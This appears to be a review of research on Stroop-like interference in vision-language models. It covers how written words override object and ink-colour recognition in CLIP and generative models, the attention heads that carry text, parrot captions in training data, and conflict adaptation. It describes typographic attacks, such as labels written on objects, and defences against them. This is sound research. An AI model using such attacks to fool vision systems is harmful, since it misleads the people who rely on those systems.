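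However, CLIP can often read text that has no meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues gave it images of random letter strings and had it find the matching string among 20,000. It succeeded for 61.77% of them, compared with 76.38% for real words. They also projected CLIP's embeddings onto a smaller set of directions, which reduced its accuracy at matching pictures of real words with their text from 76.27% to 1.39%, but reduced its accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet only from 56.72% to 50.37%. Most of what CLIP encodes about spelling is therefore separate from what it encodes about objects, as Lemesle and colleagues' conclusion would suggest, but the separation isn't complete.

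The most precise measurement comes from Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*. They isolated the effect of a word on the embedding in four steps:

1. They wrote the word on 96 photographs that contained no other text.
2. They made a control for each image by replacing the letters with a scrambled texture of the same size, colour and position.
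3. They subtracted the control's embedding from the word image's embedding and averaged the differences over the 96 photographs.
4. They subtracted the average result for all the words, which left only what was particular to this one.

Researchers calculated a direction in the embedding space for each word. They calculated one for each kind of object in a similar way, by averaging the embeddings of about 50 photographs of it and subtracting the average for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They could then compare the direction for the word "tiger" with the one for pictures of tigers.

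In a CLIP model, the object that the word named was among the ten closest of the 1,000 objects for 85.5% of the 200 words tested, and it was the closest for at least half of the words. The result was almost the same with only photographs in which a text detector found no writing, so the overlap doesn't come from labels in the photographs.

The average cosine between a word and its object was 0.237, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. Identical directions would have an angle of 0 and unrelated ones about 90. In a space of 768 dimensions, the usual width for a model of this size, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero. A cosine of 0.237 is far outside that range, which explains how such a modest overlap can put the right object near the top of the list.

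These results contradict the strong form of Lemesle and colleagues' conclusion, that the two representations share no meaning, but fit a weaker form, that they differ a great deal. Gjølbye and colleagues removed the effects of the background, the lettering and whatever all the words had in common, and averaged over many images. Lemesle and colleagues did neither, which may be why they found no shared meaning.

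Captions don't seem to be necessary for the overlap. DINOv3-H, a model trained only on images, had an average cosine similarity of 0.234, almost the same as CLIP's, and the right object was among the ten closest for 64.5% of words. Its predecessor, DINOv2, showed no overlap. Gjølbye and colleagues don't know where the association comes from, but suggest a model could learn it from words that appear near the things they name, or from other text in the same images.

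### Meaning arrives late and spelling dominates

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, tested whether vision-language models encode the meaning of a written word or mainly its appearance. They used pairs of synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and pairs of paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning. A model that encodes meaning should represent synonyms similarly and paronyms differently, while a model that encodes appearance should do the reverse.

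Wang and Ma measured the intrinsic dimension of the representations across the model's layers, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. In later layers, this number fell and the model became better at distinguishing meanings, but most of the improvement came from telling spellings apart more accurately. A clear difference based on meaning appeared only in the final block of layers. They also found that further training of this block alone made the model more resistant to typographic attacks.

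The shift to meaning is abrupt in the CLIP model that Gjølbye and colleagues studied. The object a word named was among the ten closest objects for 5.5% of words at the second-to-last layer and 85.5% at the last. Meaning also seems to come late in training. According to *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025), CLIP models learn to match an image with a picture of its written description later than they learn to read text in images.

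Even at the last layer, spelling matters more than meaning. Gjølbye and colleagues used 150 sets of three words, such as "torch", its synonym "flashlight" and the look-alike "touch". They checked whether the synonym and the look-alike were each among the ten words closest to the first word in a vocabulary of about 1,500. For comparison, they gave the same words as ordinary text to Qwen3 text encoders, which turn text into embeddings.

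| | CLIP, words as images | Qwen3, words as text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym among the ten closest | 20% | 69–74% |
| Look-alike among the ten closest | 85% | 21–26% |
| Sets in which the synonym was closer than the look-alike | 13 of 150 | 118–124 of 150 |

Vennam and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*. They found that the image encoder's representations of written text preserve relations of meaning only slightly less well than the text encoder's do. The two results may differ because CLIP's image encoder was compared with different encoders. Qwen3's encoders learned from far more language than a model trained on image captions, so CLIP's image encoder could fall well short of them and still come close to its own text encoder.

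Neither Wang and Ma nor Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether "banana" on an apple misleads a model more than "chair" does. They compared words with other words or with typical pictures of objects, not with an object in the same photograph. Their results help explain the outcome of Lemesle and colleagues' experiment but can't replace it. Gjølbye and colleagues tested 384 nouns from six categories. In CLIP, about three of the ten words closest to each noun belonged to its own category, compared with seven in the Qwen3 encoders and 1.6 expected by chance. CLIP's image encoder therefore probably places the written word "banana" only a little closer to other food words than to the names of furniture or animals.

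If CLIP has an effect like the human one, it is probably small, and a count of changed answers over thousands of mostly unrelated word-photograph pairs could easily miss it. A better experiment would compare a related and an unrelated word on the same photograph and record the change in every label's score. The two words would be equally easy to read, and their labels would fit the plain photograph equally well. Timing people on the same images would show whether the words that slow them most also raise the wrong label's score most in the model.

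## What happens inside a model when the written word wins?

Even when CLIP answers with the written word, it usually also represents the object or colour, but the word has more influence on the answer. The evidence is strongest for objects. When researchers switch off a small share of CLIP's components, without retraining, the model correctly names many objects that it had mistaken for the word written on them. The evidence on ink colours is more mixed, because CLIP seems to represent ink colour rather weakly. Few studies have looked inside generative models.

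### Changing the letters but not the ink

Teker and colleagues showed CLIP ten colour words in each of ten inks, for a total of 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. For each image, CLIP ranked ten candidate texts about the word and, separately, ten about the ink. On the incongruent images, it chose the right word 97.8% of the time and the right ink 20.0% of the time. Guessing would give 10% on either task. SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive model from Google, scored 100% on the words and 5.6% on the inks.

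CLIP could be bad at naming the ink colour of words because it doesn't register the colour of thin letters, or because the word outweighs the colour. To find out which, Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with scrambled strings such as GRIV and kept the ink, font, size and position the same. CLIP then named the ink colour for 77.8% of 500 images. For another 9.8%, its answer matched both the ink and the colour word the string resembled, so either could have produced it. CLIP evidently registers the colour of letters most of the time.

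Fading the letters reduced the word's influence only gradually. On a further set of incongruent images, CLIP's answer matched the ink color 12.2% of the time at high contrast, 16.7% at medium contrast and 32.2% at low contrast, where the word still determined about two-thirds of the answers. The match rate reached 100% when the letters blended completely into the background.

In another test, Teker and colleagues printed the nonsense word "zarp" in all ten inks and added "zarp" to the list of candidate colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. Klein found that meaningless strings also slow people down a little, but people wouldn't give "zarp" as the ink colour. CLIP preferred "zarp" to the correct colour even though "zarp" names no colour, so the preference can't depend on the word's meaning.

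The results for GRIV and "zarp" are consistent with each other if CLIP mostly picks the candidate text that contains the letters in the image, and uses the colour only when no candidate does. In that case, CLIP would never have been doing the ink task, because it would match "The text is written in red color" mainly to images that contain the word "red".

### Comparing and editing embeddings

Teker and colleagues also compared CLIP's embeddings of three sets of ten images: plain patches of colour, grey words, and coloured words. For each set they made a representational dissimilarity matrix, a grid of pairwise dissimilarities like Lemesle and colleagues', measuring dissimilarity as 1 minus the cosine similarity. They subtracted the grid for the patches from the grid for the coloured words to see what adding words changes, and subtracted the grid for the grey words from that same grid to see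 what adding colour changes. Adding words pushed the embeddings much further apart than adding colour did.

This comparison of the grids shows that CLIP separates grey words more widely than plain colours, but not how a word and a colour compete in one image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dissimilarity is 0.10 between red and blue patches, 0.20 between the words RED and BLUE in grey, and 0.25 between the coloured versions of those words. Adding words to the patches then raises the dissimilarity by 0.15, and adding colours to the grey words raises it by 0.05. The difference between these increases is 0.10, which equals the grey-word value minus the patch value (0.20 − 0.10), because the value for the coloured words cancels out.

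Steering comes closer to testing this, because it edits an embedding and checks what happens to the scores. To change red ink to blue, Teker and colleagues proceeded like this:

1. They collected the embeddings of all images with red ink, whatever the word, and did the same for blue ink.
2. For each colour, they kept the positions in the embedding whose values varied least across its images and averaged them. This gave one vector for red ink and one for blue.
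3. They took the embedding of an image with red ink, subtracted the red vector and added the blue one.
4. They compared the edited embedding with the candidate texts for red and blue ink. The edit succeeded if the text for blue scored higher.

They changed words in the same way, for instance from RED to BLUE, and also changed word and ink together.

| Edit | Success rate | Average lead of the target text (cosine) |
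| --- | --- | --- |
| Ink only | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Word only | 100% | +0.093 |
| Word and ink | 100% | +0.117 |

The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors (6.36 against 2.99 on average). The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.79, so swapping one for another changes little. Teker and colleagues conclude that the word wins because CLIP encodes words along stronger and more distinct directions than ink colours.

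That is a plausible account of CLIP, but the failed ink edits have other possible causes. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may spread colour over the embedding in a way that averaging misses. If the scores for the candidate texts about ink depend mostly on the word, as the "zarp" result suggests, then an edit that changed the ink might not affect them. The paper is also inconsistent about where the vectors come from. In the main text, they come from all images with a given ink, but the appendix mentions only congruent images, in which red ink and the word RED always occur together.

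A more direct test would remove the word without adding another and check whether the right answer comes back. Researchers have run a similar test with objects by switching off the parts of CLIP that carry text.

### Where colour and text appear in the network

The parts that respond to colour and to text aren't evenly distributed. Arias and colleagues looked at individual neurons in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network, an older design than the transformer. For each neuron, they took the pieces of Stroop images that activated it most and calculated how much of that activation came from images with a particular colour or colour word. They distinguished four kinds of responsive neuron:

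- Colour neurons respond to one colour, in the letters or the background.
- Any-word neurons respond to writing of any kind.
- Colour-word neurons respond to one colour name in any ink.
- Multimodal colour neurons respond to one colour as a word, as ink and as background.

CLIP's early layers contain many colour neurons, so the model does register colour. Colour-word neurons become more common in the deeper layers, and the layers nearest the output respond more to colour names than to colours. The multimodal neurons are fewer and appear earlier than Arias and colleagues expected from work on neurons for more complex concepts. These counts don't show how much each kind of neuron affects the answer.

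There is less evidence of this kind for generative models. Teker and colleagues steered only CLIP, and their six generative models date from 2022 to 2024. BLIP-2, one of the six, named both the word and the ink color in 31.1% of its replies to incongruent images, so it had clearly detected both in at least those cases.

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, examined a newer model, InternVL 3.5 with 4 billion parameters. Hu told the model to name the ink colours rather than read the words, then looked for internal features that became more active when the ink was red or when the word was RED. Apart from features related to conflict itself, Hu found partly overlapping groups of features for the colour and for the word in both early and late layers. The group for the word had more features in the early layers, while the group for the colour had more in the late layers.

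This is consistent with the model reading the word first and then giving the colour priority because of the instruction, but it is weak evidence. The number of features does not measure their influence, and Hu identified them with a tool built for InternVL's underlying language model, not for InternVL itself.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

Materzyńska and colleagues showed in 2022 that CLIP's final embedding still contains information about the object when a word misleads the model. They photographed 20 kinds of object with 8 misleading words, 180 photographs in all, and CLIP named 49.4% of the objects correctly. When they applied a projection that discards most of the embedding's information about spelling, accuracy on the same photographs rose to 77.2%. The experiment didn't show where in the network the text enters.

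Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the written word's influence to a small number of attention heads in *Dyslexify*. The transformer versions of CLIP split an image into patches and add a summary token, a list of numbers that collects information from the patches and becomes the image's embedding. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each drawing information from different patches.

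Hufe and colleagues first wrote a wrong label on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to identify the object and another to identify the written word. The object probes became gradually more accurate from layer to layer. The word probes did poorly in the early layers, then became much more accurate within a few layers in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

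To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention to the patches that went to the text. A few heads in the second half of the network stood out, and the word became easy to read only after those layers. They then tried switching off heads in order of this score, and kept a head off if that improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model. The table shows the percentage of objects that each model named correctly; the figures for the original models are calculated from the changes that Hufe and colleagues report.

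| CLIP model | Misleading text, all heads on | Misleading text, text heads off | No added text, all heads on | No added text, text heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Switching off these heads restored between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to misleading text, and had almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary images. The rest of the loss may come from other routes by which text affects the model's output, or from letters that cover part of the object. Accuracy also rose on real photographs. On Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, it rose by 31 percentage points for ViT-B but only 10 for ViT-L.

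A head that attends to the summary token instead of the patches passes on little information from the image. Hufe and colleagues also reduced the written word's influence by forcing the text heads to attend more to this token, and increased it by forcing them to attend less. In one example, the classification of a photograph of a gun with "banana" written on it changed from 96.8% "banana" to 75.4% "firearm". This is good evidence that the heads cause the errors and don't merely become active at the same time.

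Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) later found heads of this kind without any labelled images, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They split each head's output into features and looked at which images activated each feature. For some heads, these images looked alike, such as pictures of mallards, while for others they had little in common except similar lettering. Suppressing the heads in this second group raised average accuracy across five CLIP models from 45.6% to 82.4% on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, and lowered it from 81.5% to 80.5% on ordinary images. On three other collections with misleading text, accuracy rose by between 15 and 18 points.

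Liu and colleagues also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. This kept accuracy at 81.4% on ordinary images and reached 76.8% on the photographs with misleading words. So CLIP often has enough information to identify the object, but a few heads add a stronger signal for the word. None of these experiments involved naming a word's ink colour, so it isn't certain that the same intervention would work on a Stroop task.

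### Why finding the colour isn't enough

A successful probe shows that the colour or object can be worked out from a model's internal activity, but the model may not use that information. The probe might even have learned the task by itself. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* by training a second probe on the same activity with randomly shuffled labels. If the real probe does much better, the information must come from the model. Colour was the easiest attribute to read in the eight vision-language models they tested on scenes of simple objects. Those models encode colour, but the test can't show whether colour would affect their answers when a word contradicts it.

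A model can hold information that it doesn't mainly rely on. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in a generative model, the internal representation of the question takes up information from the image. When the researchers replaced the image with noise but kept that representation, the model could still answer correctly. With the real image available, it relied mainly on a more direct route from the image and used the copy in the question only as a secondary source.

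A failed probe is not conclusive either. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), linear probes decoded objects and their typical colours poorly from the image encoders of two generative models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl. The same information became easy to decode again later in the models, so the encoders had not lost it.

Switching off attention heads gives better evidence than a probe because it adds no new classifier. CLIP itself classifies the object as a gun once the text heads are off. This shows only that the information about the object is sufficient when the word doesn't interfere, not how much that information affected the output when the word did.

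### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Materzyńska and colleagues suspected that CLIP confuses words with objects because products, signs and labels in its training images often carry the name of the thing they show. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, using LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They used software to read the text in every image and compared it with the caption, which they called a "parrot caption" if it repeated at least one word from the image.

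| Images in LAION-2B | Number | Share of all images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,985 million | 100% |
| With text | 1,084 million | 54.6% |
| With a word that the caption repeats | 664 million | 33.4% |

Of the images with text, 61% therefore have a parrot caption. The paper's introduction gives a figure above 90%, which doesn't match these counts. Of the words in the captions, 15.4% also appear in the image. Counting near matches, to allow for errors by the text-recognition software, raises this to 30.5%.

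LAION-2B is the training data for OpenCLIP, the model family that Hufe and colleagues studied, not for OpenAI's original CLIP. LAION-2B's makers filtered it using the original CLIP's scores, which probably increased the share of parrot captions. In CC12M, which was assembled without CLIP, only 6.2% of caption words appear as text in the image.

Lin and colleagues then trained small CLIP models on different selections of three million image-caption pairs. Models trained only on images containing text were best at matching written words but much worse at recognising objects. This loss depended more on whether the captions repeated the text than on whether the images contained it. When every image contained text but no caption repeated it, a model classified 19.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, close to the 20.4% of a model trained on a random selection. When every word of every caption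 appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. Evidently, a model can learn to match images to captions by reading while learning very little about objects.

They didn't test these models with typographic attacks, so the link to attacks is indirect, but the result supports the comparison between training on captions and human reading practice. They also trained a larger model on 107 million images in which their software had found no text. It matched pictures of words with the same words in text much less strongly than the original CLIP did. It classified 52.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 63.3% for CLIP, which had almost four times as many training images. A model can therefore learn to recognise objects from captions without learning to read as well as CLIP does.

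### When the word is the better guide

With training data like this, trusting the word can be the right choice. Suppose that a picture seems to show an apple with "iPod" written on it, and that its caption is either "a photo of an iPod" or "a photo of a Granny Smith". If the two captions are equally common, the odds in favour of "iPod" are two ratios multiplied together:

odds = (how often "iPod" is visible with an iPod caption ÷ how often with a Granny Smith caption) × (how often an image looks like an apple with an iPod caption ÷ how often with a Granny Smith caption)

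For simplicity, this treats the writing and the object's appearance as independent once the caption is known. For LAION-2B, 15.4% is a rough estimate of how often a caption's word is visible in the image. The other values are invented. Suppose that "iPod" appears on one in 10,000 pictures captioned as Granny Smiths, and that 900 in 1,000 pictures captioned as Granny Smiths look like an apple, as does one in 1,000 captioned as iPods.

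| Source of the picture | Ratio for the writing | Ratio for the appearance | Odds, iPod to Granny Smith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B | 0.154 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,540 | 1 ÷ 900 | 1.7 to 1 |
| CC12M | 0.062 ÷ 0.0001 = 620 | 1 ÷ 900 | 0.7 to 1 |
| An attacker | 1 | 1 ÷ 900 | 1 to 900 |

In the LAION row, "iPod" is the better guess even though the picture looks like an apple, because a stray "iPod" on an apple is so rare. In the CC12M row, the word is weaker evidence, so "apple" is the better guess. A jar of white powder might look equally like either of two possible contents, in which case the ratio for appearance would be 1 and the odds would favour the label by 1,540 to 1. The last row assumes an attacker who writes "iPod" on apples as often as it appears on iPods. The word then carries no information, but a model trained on LAION would still apply a factor of 1,540.

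The calculation suggests that relying on a word is reasonable when words rarely appear on the wrong things or when appearance is a poor guide. It also suggests why CLIP might encode ink colours weakly. The caption of a poster that says RED in blue ink is more likely to repeat "red" than to mention the blue, so encoding the ink colour does little to reduce CLIP's training loss.

### An image encoder that never receives the question

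These findings support part of the interference explanation. CLIP's embedding reflects the object, but the word affects it more, and reducing the word's effect restores many of the correct answers. However, the explanation also assumes that the question directs processing towards the object or the ink. This doesn't happen in CLIP's image encoder, which receives only the image and so produces the same embedding whatever the candidate texts ask about.

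In that encoder, training fixes the weights at values that suit captions from the web, and the task doesn't change them. There is therefore no real difference between a word pathway that is too strong and a task weight that is wrong. Researchers weaken the word's influence from outside by switching off the text heads, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' network the task instruction weakens it. Both this and CLIP's choice of "zarp" as a colour fit the explanation that CLIP lacks a rule about which cue to use.

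Generative models can use the question, but usually only after the image encoder has processed the image. Some of their errors seem to begin in the encoder. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) switched off text heads in the image encoders of several generative models, and the models then answered more questions correctly about images with misleading text. In models that use the question only after encoding, a clearer question can change how the language model uses the encoder's output but not the output itself.

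## Do models adjust to conflict as people do?

Some generative models adjust to conflict in a similar way to people, naming the ink colour of a conflicting word more confidently when the previous word also conflicted with its ink. Larger models also tend to handle conflict better than smaller ones, much as people do better with more time. It is less clear whether cognitive control produces either pattern. Seeing one conflicting word may just make the task clearer for the next, and large models differ from small ones in many ways besides how much computation they do.

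### The case for a humanlike effect

The broadest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested 47 vision-language models, including open ones with 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, on seven kinds of conflict task. Some are the classic Stroop and flanker tasks, and there are also "squared" versions, which add a second conflict. Others use realistic images, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard", an elated person labelled "miserable", or a giraffe in the ocean with a question about where giraffes naturally live. Wang and colleagues report a total of 4,410 tasks, but that matches the count for the three realistic kinds alone, and their counts for all seven add up to 7,142.

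Conflicting cues lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 56.7% on the standard tasks and from 63.4% to 29.7% on the squared tasks. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, the smaller models were much less accurate when the cues conflicted, while the larger models were about equally accurate with or without conflict.

Wang and colleagues compare the effect of model size with the effect of time on people. In experiments that control how long people see a stimulus before they answer, people guess when they have less than roughly 200 milliseconds. Between 200 and about 400 milliseconds, the distractors easily mislead them, and with more time they mostly overcome the conflict. On the squared tasks, small models guessed, like people who have had no time. Larger models scored above chance on congruent trials but below chance on incongruent ones, like people who have had some time but too little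 to overcome the conflict.

The Stroop and flanker tasks offer two answers, so guessing gives 50%, and a score well below that means something is biasing the model towards the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues argue that a model relying on a superficial shortcut would simply have improved with size. They take the dip below chance as a sign that larger models process the conflict, and conclude that humanlike control can emerge through training and scale.

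### Which conflicts mislead the models

The same paper's results by task give a different impression from its overall averages. The table shows some of these results, in per cent.

| Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the ink colour | 96.8 | 93.1 | 3.7 |
| Reading the colour word | 95.3 | 93.8 | 1.5 |
| Flanker, numbers | 85.9 | 82.4 | 3.5 |
| Naming an object with a word over it | 97.7 | 81.3 | 16.4 |
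| Naming an attribute with a wrong label | 97.1 | 56.2 | 40.9 |
| Squared Stroop | 59.1 | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Squared flanker, numbers | 57.8 | 34.4 | 23.4 |
| Squared flanker, letters | 56.4 | 32.9 | 23.5 |

On the plain Stroop task, the models scored 3.7 points lower under conflict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large drops are on pictures with wrong labels and on the squared tasks. So, at least in this breakdown, the claim of a robust congruency effect on every task doesn't hold for the plain Stroop task.

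The two sets of figures are also inconsistent. The lowest congruent score on any standard task is 85.9%, so the average can't be 85.2% if both come from the same results. The statistics published with the averages imply about 100 pairs of scores in each comparison, not 47, so the averages may include models that the breakdown leaves out. The drop on flanker-style tasks is also over 40 points in the main text but less than 4 in the breakdown. Conflict clearly lowers accuracy on some tasks, but the headline averages don't reliably show by how much.

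People find it easier to read a word than to name the ink it is printed in when the two conflict. On photographs with words over them, the models averaged 82.0% when asked about the text and 72.1% when asked about the object, and 35 of the 47 did clearly better on the text. On the Stroop images, 37 of 43 models scored within five points on the word and the ink. The models therefore show something like the human asymmetry when a word conflicts with an object, but mostly not when it conflicts with its ink. However, the Stroop images had only two options and scores were above 90%, which leaves little room for an asymmetry to show.

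### Why model size is not the same as time

Giving a person another 200 milliseconds changes only the time available, but moving from a model with 4 billion parameters to one with 70 billion can also change the training data, the image encoder and the fine-tuning. A curve of accuracy against size therefore compares different models, and a fairer human counterpart might be a comparison of children of different ages. Interference rises and then falls as children learn to read. A similar pattern across model sizes could also reflect a change in skill, and would be little evidence of how any single model deals with a conflict.

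The human curve also comes from people doing one task, while the model curve combines results from two sets of tasks. The guessing and the dip come from the squared tasks, and the recovery comes from the standard tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the largest models don't recover fully on the squared tasks, whereas people resolve the conflict if they have enough time. They attribute this to the limited scale of current models. But the recovery is the part of the human curve that shows control, because the dip only shows that the distractor had an early influence.

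Some artificial networks do vary in how long they take to respond. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (2025) describes a small network in which one map of units represents meanings and another represents words, and activation passes between them until the word map settles on a colour name. The network named the colour correctly on 100% of congruent trials and 83.0% of incongruent ones. Even when it was correct, it took longer to settle on incongruent trials. Changing one setting made the network slower but reduced its errors under conflict, and the opposite change made it faster but less accurate. People make the same trade-off between speed and accuracy, which can't be shown by comparing models of different sizes.

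### Scoring below chance without any control

A model can score below chance on the squared tasks just by following the wrong rule. *Machine Psychophysics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by largely the same team, explains how these tasks work. In the squared Stroop task, the model sees a coloured target word and two other coloured words as options, and has to choose the option whose meaning matches the target's ink colour. A model might instead pick the option that looks most like the target.

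| Trial | Target | Options | Correct option | Most similar option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congruent | RED in red | RED in red, BLUE in blue | RED in red | RED in red |
| Incongruent | RED in blue | BLUE in red, RED in blue | BLUE in red | RED in blue |

This model gets every congruent trial right and every incongruent trial wrong, with no competition between answers and nothing to suppress. A small model that can't compare the words reliably would guess instead, so accuracy on incongruent trials would fall from 50% towards zero as models improved. This superficial shortcut therefore produces the dip that is supposed to rule shortcuts out.

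The average scores fit this explanation surprisingly well. If models apply the wrong rule on a share w of trials, apply the right rule on a share r, and guess on the rest, then

congruent accuracy = w + r + (1 − w − r)/2

incongruent accuracy = r + (1 − w − r)/2

The two add up to 1 + r, so any use of the right rule should push the sum above 100%. The sum is 95.7% for the squared Stroop task, and 92.2% and 89.3% for the squared flanker tasks. Some other kind of error must have lowered these sums, perhaps replies that named neither option. Some models may still apply the right rule often, since other models could offset them in the average. But the averages provide no evidence that models applied the right rule and sometimes failed because of interference.

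Luo and colleagues also included trials with a conflict only in the target or only in the options, and found that accuracy differed between nearly every pair of conditions. Models using a wrong rule could also produce these differences. A model that matches word to word is right when only the options conflict (for example, when the target is RED in red and the options are RED in blue and BLUE in red) and wrong when only the target does. A model that matches ink to ink shows the reverse pattern. Checking which pattern each model follows would help to distinguish models that use a wrong rule from those that make mistakes in applying the right one.

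### Control that nobody built in

The best evidence for control in the study by Wang and colleagues is the models' high accuracy on the plain Stroop task. On conflicting images, the models averaged 93.8% when asked for the word and 93.1% when asked for the ink color. A model that always reported the word would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the second, so the question must have largely determined which cue these models used. Selecting information according to a goal is cognitive control in a minimal sense.

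Wang and colleagues point out that Cohen and colleagues' network and many later models of the Stroop task have hand-built parts for control, while vision-language models have no such parts and learn end to end by predicting the next piece of text. Patel, whose team found that accuracy collapsed on long lists of words, is more sceptical. In the interview with Dolan, Patel calls it an "implicit wager" of the technology industry that executive control will emerge from more scale and data.

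Patel may disagree with Wang and colleagues less about the results than about what counts as control. Patel's standard is a rule that sets priorities from the start and keeps to them in any context, without heavy training on the particular task. High accuracy on single words with two options doesn't meet that standard, but it does show that a model can learn to use the question to select the cue, at least for a short while. Training may also have produced a control mechanism even though nobody built one by hand.

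### Two words in one image

Hu looked for such a mechanism, and for conflict adaptation, the tendency of people to handle a conflicting trial better after another conflicting trial. Each of Hu's images contains two colour words, side by side or one above the other, and the model has to name both ink colours in order. Either word can match its ink or conflict with it. With six colours, this gives 630 sequences for each arrangement:

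| First word | Second word | Sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congruent | Congruent | 30 |
| Congruent | Incongruent | 120 |
| Incongruent | Congruent | 120 |
| Incongruent | Incongruent | 360 |

Hu instructed the models not to read the words and to report only the ink colours, then measured the log probability that each model gave to the correct second colour. This is more sensitive than counting errors because a model can answer every trial correctly and still give the correct colour a lower probability on some of them.

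When the second word conflicted with its colour, 12 of the 13 open models that Hu tested gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted. The exception, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 VL, showed the opposite. It answered every trial correctly, so Hu suspects that the task was too easy for it to show the effect. If each model were equally likely to show either result, at least 12 of the 13 would show the predicted effect only about once in 600 tries. But the models come from just four families, so they aren't 13 independent tests.

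*The role of temporal predictability for early attentional adjustments after conflict* notes a common objection to experiments on people, that apparent conflict adaptation can partly reflect repeated stimulus features or learning which features go together. Hu's two words never share a colour, either as ink or as meaning, so repeated colours can't explain the result. Each image is a separate test, so the model can't learn over many trials that conflict is common.

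Hu acknowledges a simpler explanation, that the first conflict may clarify the task. Suppose the first word is RED in red ink and the model answers "red". This answer is right whether the task is to read the word or to name the ink. If the first word is RED in blue ink and the model answers "blue", the answer is right only if the task is to name the ink. That answer then serves as an example for the second word. A model that continues the pattern would do better after a conflict without detecting conflict or increasing its control.

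The instructions were explicit, so confusion about the task is less likely, but a model can follow an instruction more consistently after an example. Making the first item a row of Xs in blue ink could separate the explanations. The answer "blue" would then show that the task is to name the ink colour, without a conflicting colour word. If the Xs helped with the second word as much as a conflicting word does, the improvement would probably not be due to conflict itself.

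The distinction isn't perfectly sharp in people either. According to *The role of temporal predictability for early attentional adjustments after conflict*, some recent theories treat learning as the mechanism behind cognitive control rather than a nuisance to exclude. But people doing a Stroop task usually know from the start that they should name the ink, whereas for the models that is in doubt.

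### Removing the features that respond to conflict

Hu examined the internal features of InternVL 3.5 to find out how the model handles the conflict. One group of features, in layers 24 and 25, was more active on a conflicting second word when the first word also conflicted. Hu then set these features to zero and reran the same trials.

| First word, with a conflicting second word | Errors before | Errors after |
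| --- | --- | --- |
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

These percentages correspond to a rise from 21 to 71 errors in the 120 sequences with a congruent first word, and from 9 to 75 in the 360 with an incongruent one. Removing the features had little effect when the second word was congruent. Hu concludes that the features matter for resolving conflict.

The features affect the answers, but they may not be specific to conflict. A model that had lost the ability to name ink colours would still get congruent words right by reading them. To rule this out, Hu would need neutral items, such as coloured Xs, on which reading doesn't give the answer. Removing the features may also have done wider damage, since the model then sometimes answered "ink" in place of the second colour, which it had never done before. The features are also active in many unrelated contexts and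 have no clear meaning, which suggested to Hu that they serve a general function.

These features also can't be the only source of the adaptation, because much of it survived their removal. The model still did far better on a conflicting second word when the first word had also conflicted. The difference in error rates grew from 15 points to 38, although the ratio between them fell from 7 to about 2.8. This would make sense if the adaptation came mainly from the model's own first answer, which it can still read.

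### Adaptation over longer lists

In an abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News, Patel and colleagues conclude the opposite, that transformers fail "to up-regulate control adaptively under rising interference". The abstract's evidence is that performance collapses on long lists of conflicting words. This doesn't measure conflict adaptation directly, because a model could adapt from one word to the next and still lose track of the instruction by the twentieth word.

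A system with a feedback loop like the one Botvinick and colleagues proposed should do well on a long list of conflicting words, because control should build up over the first few words and then stay high. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse as the lists grew, which is strong evidence that any such adjustment was too weak to maintain their performance.

The models were even less accurate on mixed lists, according to PNAS Nexus. This looks more like adaptation, since congruent words also increase interference in people. If the feedback loop is the explanation, they would do so by weakening control. In a model, each congruent word could instead leave the task ambiguous, because the written word would be the right answer under either interpretation.

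A model's reliance on its earlier answers could produce both Hu's result and the collapse. Each answer to a conflicting word becomes an example in the reply, so the model is more likely to name the ink after a correct answer and to read the word after an intrusion error. A list of 40 gives many chances for such an error, which could spread through the rest of the list. People, by contrast, tend to become slower and more accurate after a mistake. An experimenter could test this explanation by writing the first answer for the model, correctly on some trials and incorrectly on others, and checking the second.

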